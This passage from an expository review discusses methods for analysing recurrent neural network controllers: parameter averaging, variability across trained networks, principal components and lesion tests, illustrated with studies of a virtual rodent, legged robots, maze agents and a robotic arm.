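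The shared principles may be less specific to walking than they look. A CTRNN's neurons saturate, so many of the rhythms it can produce will consist of neurons switching one after another. Comparing these walkers with networks that oscillate but walk badly would show which principles are specific to good walkers. The variability is harder to explain away. It suggests that the circle-catching agent's general scheme of scanning and stopping is also more likely to recur in other agents than its particular connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9.

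### Why the average of good networks can be a bad network

When individuals vary, it is tempting to average them and analyse the result. The two-neuron oscillator from the discussion of attractors shows how badly this can go. Suppose that evolution finds it twice, but with the neurons numbered the other way round the second time:

| | First network | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-weight of neuron 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
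| Self-weight of neuron 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Weight from 1 to 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Weight from 2 to 1 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bias of neuron 1 | 0 | −6 | −3 |
| Bias of neuron 2 | −6 | 0 | −3 |
| Behaviour | Oscillates | Oscillates | Never oscillates |

The average network consists of two unconnected neurons, each of which stores one bit. It has no rhythm at all.

Matching up the neurons before averaging would solve this problem, but averaging can fail even when the neurons are matched. Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row, and the agent works only if their weights multiply to about 4. Weights of 1 and 4 work, and so do 4 and 1. Their average, 2.5 and 2.5, gives 6.25, which is too high. The good combinations lie along a curve, and the average of two points on a curve usually lies off it. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, a paper on a circuit of heart motor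 neurons, makes the same point about measurements from animals, whose averages can mislead when the values come from a concave region.

Averaging parameters does no harm where the good values lie nearly on a straight line. In the oscillator with a slow second neuron, changing three parameters together left the switching thresholds at 0.32 and 0.68, and the network halfway between the old and new parameters has the same thresholds. But the analyst can only know this by testing the average network.

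*Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) describes the classic demonstration, a 2002 study that began with 2,000 models of a single neuron. In 164 of them, each burst of activity was a single spike followed by a plateau. These 164 behaved almost identically, although the strengths of their sodium and potassium currents varied considerably. The model built from their average values fired three spikes per burst instead of one.

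Real nervous systems vary too. Marder's group found that a given property of an identified neuron can differ two- to sixfold between crabs. The rhythm these neurons produce looks normal in every animal at 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, but at high temperatures it fails differently in each crab. Changing the wall height similarly separated C1 from C2. An analyst with a population of evolved agents can therefore use a harsh test to sort them into groups before looking inside any of them, and then analyse real individuals from each group.

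### How far networks trained on one task differ

Recent work measures this variation in much larger samples, though in networks that learned by supervised training, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce output error. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks: remembering the last pulse on each of several inputs, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from direction and speed. The basic experiment used 50 networks of 128 neurons for each task, with different random starting weights, and trained them until all had a similarly low error.

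The researchers compared the networks in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay between the pulses, and measured how widely the errors varied between networks. For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to each network's activity that predicts the next moment from the recent past, then measured how far apart two such rules remained after the best possible rotation of one onto the other. For weights, they used

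$$d(W_1,W_2)=\min_{P}\,\big\lVert W_1-P^{\top}W_2P\big\rVert$$

where *P* runs over all the ways of renumbering the neurons. This distance is zero for the two oscillators in the table above, as it should be.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. This held whether the researchers added inputs and outputs to all four tasks, lengthened the delay between the two pulses, or required a second kind of answer. Behaviour in the longer trials also became more alike. Larger networks differed less in dynamics, weights and behaviour.

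In a summary with the same title, Huang and Rajan (2026) add that similar dynamics do not guarantee similar behaviour in new conditions. When training reshaped the networks' internal activity more strongly, their dynamics became more alike, but their responses to longer trials became less alike. Huang and Rajan ask how far we can trust conclusions from a single network.

The answer may be discouraging for evolved agents, because most of those analysed in depth are very small and do simple tasks, the conditions in which Huang and colleagues would expect dynamics to vary most. However, applying their result to a network of five interneurons is a long extrapolation, and the effect of size depended on a special control. Enlarging a network tends to make training rely more on its random starting weights, so the researchers cancelled this by adjusting a training setting that has no equivalent in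 a genetic algorithm.

An average distance also does not show whether the networks form a few distinct types or a continuous spread. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings arrived at qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* likewise reports several internal structures for one task, but one feature, the relative independence of the neurons behind the slow theta rhythm, appeared in most of the training runs. A feature that recurs this often is a reasonable candidate for a general finding, unlike one that appears in a single run.

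Agreement between networks can also mislead, because it may come from the training method rather than the task. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a training method that penalises a network for activity resembling that of earlier networks. The new networks did the same standard tasks without the stable equilibria and slow regions that ordinary training produces. They held the information in constantly changing patterns of activity, and did better than ordinarily trained networks in some difficult new conditions. So even if 50 trained networks all use equilibria, the task may not require them, and evolution might well find another solution.

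### Principal components and what they leave out

Beer's tests with falling objects would need the same number of trials for a network of any size, because they don't look inside the network. Lesion studies become harder as networks grow. Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of lesion orders, but a layer of 512 neurons already has 130,816 pairs to check for interactions, so they usually silence whole groups instead. The search for equilibria and slow points still works with 1,000 neurons, but researchers can no longer choose a few informative variables by eye, as Beer did with *x*, *y* and interneuron 9.

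The usual substitute is principal component analysis. The analyst records the outputs of all *N* neurons at many moments, so that each moment is a point **x** in an *N*-dimensional space, and then finds the direction along which the points are most spread out. This is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In symbols, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix *C*, which records how each pair of neurons varies together:

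$$C\,\mathbf{v}_k=\lambda_k\mathbf{v}_k,\qquad z_k=\mathbf{v}_k\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activity, $z_k$ is the position along component *k*, and $\lambda_k$ divided by the sum of all the λs is the share of the variance that component *k* explains. A plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$ is the two-dimensional projection that preserves the most variance.

Like any plot of a few variables, such a picture can make separate paths appear to cross. A worse problem is that the method ranks directions by how much the activity varies along them, which need not match how much they affect behaviour. Suppose five neurons in a chain become active one after another, each three times as strongly as the one before, and the last drives the output. If the first reaches 1, the last reaches 81. Since variance goes with the square of activity, the last neuron accounts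 for 89% of the total variance and the first for about 0.01%. Yet adding 1 to the first neuron's activity while it is active changes the output by 81, whereas doing the same to the last neuron changes it by only 1. A plot of the leading components would therefore leave out the first neuron, where a small disturbance has the largest effect on the output.

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, show when networks of this kind arise. Their networks have to reproduce the size of a brief pulse after a delay, and several designs can do it. If the aim is to keep the weights small, the best solution is a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay, and the direction with the most variance also drives the output. If the aim is to keep the activity small, the best solutions resemble the amplifying chain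 but also have feedback connections. The signal stays tiny for most of the delay and grows just before the network has to produce its output. In these networks, the directions with the most variance were not those with the most influence on the output.

The chain-like networks were also the most sensitive to noise, since they amplify any disturbance along with the signal. Qian and Pehlevan did not study evolved controllers, but their results offer some guidance for analysing them. There is particular reason to doubt the leading components when the fitness rule penalises activity, and there should be less when the controllers evolved with noise.

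### Four controllers with hundreds of neurons

Most of the larger controllers that researchers have analysed in this way learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The main exception is a group of evolved maze-solving agents, described below.

An early example is the simulated rat that Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built in *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*. It had 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and sensors in its body. A single network learned four tasks: running along a corridor with gaps, collecting objects in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and touching a ball twice, 800 milliseconds apart. The network had to identify the task from its visual input. It had a "core" layer, followed by one to three "policy" layers that produced the movements.

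Activity in the core usually changed over 1 to 10 seconds and differed between tasks, while activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second and was more alike across tasks. To test this division of labour, Merel and colleagues took the neurons whose activity changed most during a movement and held them at their average. When they held 64 neurons in the final policy layer, the rat could no longer perform its spinning jump properly. When they did the same to core neurons, it still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. They also forced a recorded pattern of activity onto a layer, which in some cases made the rat spin. This worked more reliably in layers nearer the motors.

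These results are more useful as a test of the methods than as a discovery about the network. The designers had trained the core to predict reward and the policy layers to choose movements, so they already knew roughly what each part should do, and the analysis recovered it. An evolved network has no layers labelled by function. Lesioning 64 neurons removes half of a policy layer, and so large a lesion so close to the motors would probably disturb movement whatever the neurons compute. The tests covered two training runs.

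In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) used equilibria to explain why one controller is more robust than another. Their simulated four-legged robot had a recurrent layer of 128 memory cells, with two variables per cell. They trained two versions, one with the training algorithm tracing the effects of the recurrent connections back 16 time steps and the other with it tracing them back 4. To measure robustness, they pushed walking robots sideways with 17 different forces, for 100 or 200 milliseconds. They ran each test on 100 robots for each of six controllers, some without recurrent layers, for a total of 20,400 trials. When training had included random pushes, the 16-step controller reliably withstood at least three times the robot's body weight from either side, while the 4-step controller withstood 2.5 times body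 weight from one side and 1.5 times from the other.

| | 16-step controller | 4-step controller |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibria | 2 | 2 |
| Saddles | 1 | 4 |
| Marginally stable equilibria | 0 | 1 |
| Told to stand still, with no sensory input | Balances | Steps on the spot |
| Recurrent state set to zero while walking | | Keeps walking |

Rush and colleagues conclude that the 4-step controller relies more on sensory input and less on its memory. Erasing the memory did not stop the robot, which directly supports this. They also conclude that fragile controllers have more equilibria with unstable directions, but this rests on one network of each kind. The number of such equilibria cannot fully explain robustness, because a controller with no recurrent layer, and therefore no such equilibria, withstood pushes better than the 4-step one.

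Rush and colleagues also tested their principal components by intervention, which few such studies do. A sudden change along the first component shifted the timing of the robot's steps if it was in line with the path the activity was following, but had almost no effect if it cut across that path. The same change along the fourth component had little effect. The leading components therefore matter for this robot's walking. They acknowledge, however, that a plot of the first two components is incomplete. In that plot, the state seems to move straight towards the stable equilibria, whereas in the full space it spirals.

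*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* covers several kinds of network and two training methods. The maze agents were trained with evolution strategies, an algorithm that tries many randomly altered copies of a network and shifts its weights towards the better ones. The agents for a set of video games were trained with reinforcement learning. Each agent repeated the same maze or level many times, keeping its internal state each time it returned to the start. Once it had found a good route, its activity settled into a closed loop.

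To check that the loops were closed in the full space, the researchers measured the gap between each loop's start and end across all the neurons, which was about 0.00001. After small disturbances, the activity usually returned to the loop. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, two games in which the agent has to keep reacting to moving opponents or fish.

The loops are not very surprising, because any network in which the effect of past states fades will settle into a loop when its input repeats. Suppose that each step shrinks the difference between any two network states to at most a fraction λ of its previous size. After a round of *T* steps with the same inputs, the difference is at most $\lambda^T$ of its original size, or 12% for λ = 0.9 and *T* = 20. Repeated rounds therefore bring the network to the same cycle from any starting state.

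To address this, the researchers fed recorded observations to the network from 100,000 random states and kept only the cycles that produced the same actions as the original agent. Most cycles did not, so a repeating input is not enough to produce a cycle that can sustain the behaviour. They then looked for the directions in the state space that best matched differences in the agent's route. When they set only those directions to the values for a good route and randomised the rest, the agent typically found the route in about 50 steps instead of 250. The advantage disappeared when they randomised only those directions. These results are much stronger evidence than the cycles because they show that the agent uses the information.

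The fourth controller moves a physical arm. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, trained a network of 512 recurrent neurons in simulation, then connected it to a real arm with 12 independently controlled artificial muscles. The arm reached its targets with an average error below 5 mm. During each reach, the network's activity seemed to rotate, as activity in monkey motor cortex does.

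To measure the rotation, Chen and colleagues used jPCA, a method that first reduces the activity to its main components and then fits the equation

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt}=M\mathbf{x},\qquad M^{\top}=-M$$

The condition on *M* means that the state always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the centre, so the fitted rule can only describe rotation. The method will find a best rotation in any data, so the test is how well that rotation fits. Here the fit was significantly better than in artificial data with the same covariances.

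Chen and colleagues then worked out what movement the strongest rotating signal would produce alone. It was nearly perpendicular to the reach, and they propose that the rotation corrects the arm's course. Some of this could be chance, since a random direction in three dimensions has a 50% probability of lying within 30 degrees of perpendicular to any given line. However, in an arm with only three control channels, the angle departed substantially from 90 degrees, which chance would not explain.

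The rotating part accounted for less than 15% of the variance, so an analyst who kept only what explained most of the activity might have discarded it. Yet cutting the output connections of the neurons that contributed most to it increased the reaching error by more than cutting random ones. This shows that those neurons matter, but not that the rotation does, because the same neurons can also contribute to the rest of the activity. A more direct test would remove the rotation and keep everything else:

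$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-VV^{\top}(\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

where the columns of *V* are the perpendicular unit directions that span the rotation. The analyst would replace **x** with **x**′ at every step while the arm moves, and compare the result with the removal of other directions that explain as much variance.

### Which findings depend on training

The calculations in these studies work on any network whose equations the analyst knows, so researchers could apply them unchanged to evolved controllers. The warning about low-variance components also applies regardless of how a network was produced.

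Claims about what networks usually do, however, can depend on the training method. The rodent's division between core and policy came partly from how its designers trained each part. The difference between the two legged robots came from a setting in the training algorithm that a genetic algorithm does not have. The method can matter even when the kind of network and the task are the same, as it did for the simulated rats on bumpy ground. The loops in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* are the most likely to hold for both methods, because they appeared with both. But evolution strategies adjust only the weights of a fixed design, whereas many genetic algorithms also change the wiring, and all the tasks consisted of repeated rounds.

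### Likeness to a brain

Several of these studies compare their networks with recordings from animals, but a similarity between the two can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. For example, Merel and colleagues found rotation in every layer of their rodent's network, including the core, which does not control the muscles directly. They think it probably reflects neurons becoming active one after another. Many different circuits, including a simple chain, can produce such a sequence.

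Chen and colleagues compared their robot arm with recordings of 141 neurons in a monkey's motor cortex. They found the linear mapping that best converted the neurons' activity into the monkey's movements, then applied it to the rotating signal alone. The result swung from side to side across the path of the reach, as in the robot. This is a more specific resemblance than rotation alone. But nobody altered the monkey's neurons, so the signal may correlate with sideways movement without causing it. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether rotation in the motor cortex comes from its internal connections or from delayed sensory feedback. The robot shows that a network can produce rotating activity and use it to reach accurately, so it is worth testing whether monkeys do the same.

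Qian and Pehlevan made a more informative comparison, because they tested several alternatives. Other researchers had found that, in a part of the mouse brain that prepares movements, directions of neural activity with little variance can have a large effect on behaviour. Qian and Pehlevan varied how strongly their model networks had to limit their activity and resist noise, and looked for the combination that best reproduced this pattern. The closest match came from networks that had to resist noise and moderately limit their activity. This result is evidence against some of the alternatives. Showing that a single network resembles a brain would not provide such evidence. Going beyond resemblance would require using the model to predict what happens when an experimenter disturbs a particular pattern of activity in the animal, and then doing the experiment.
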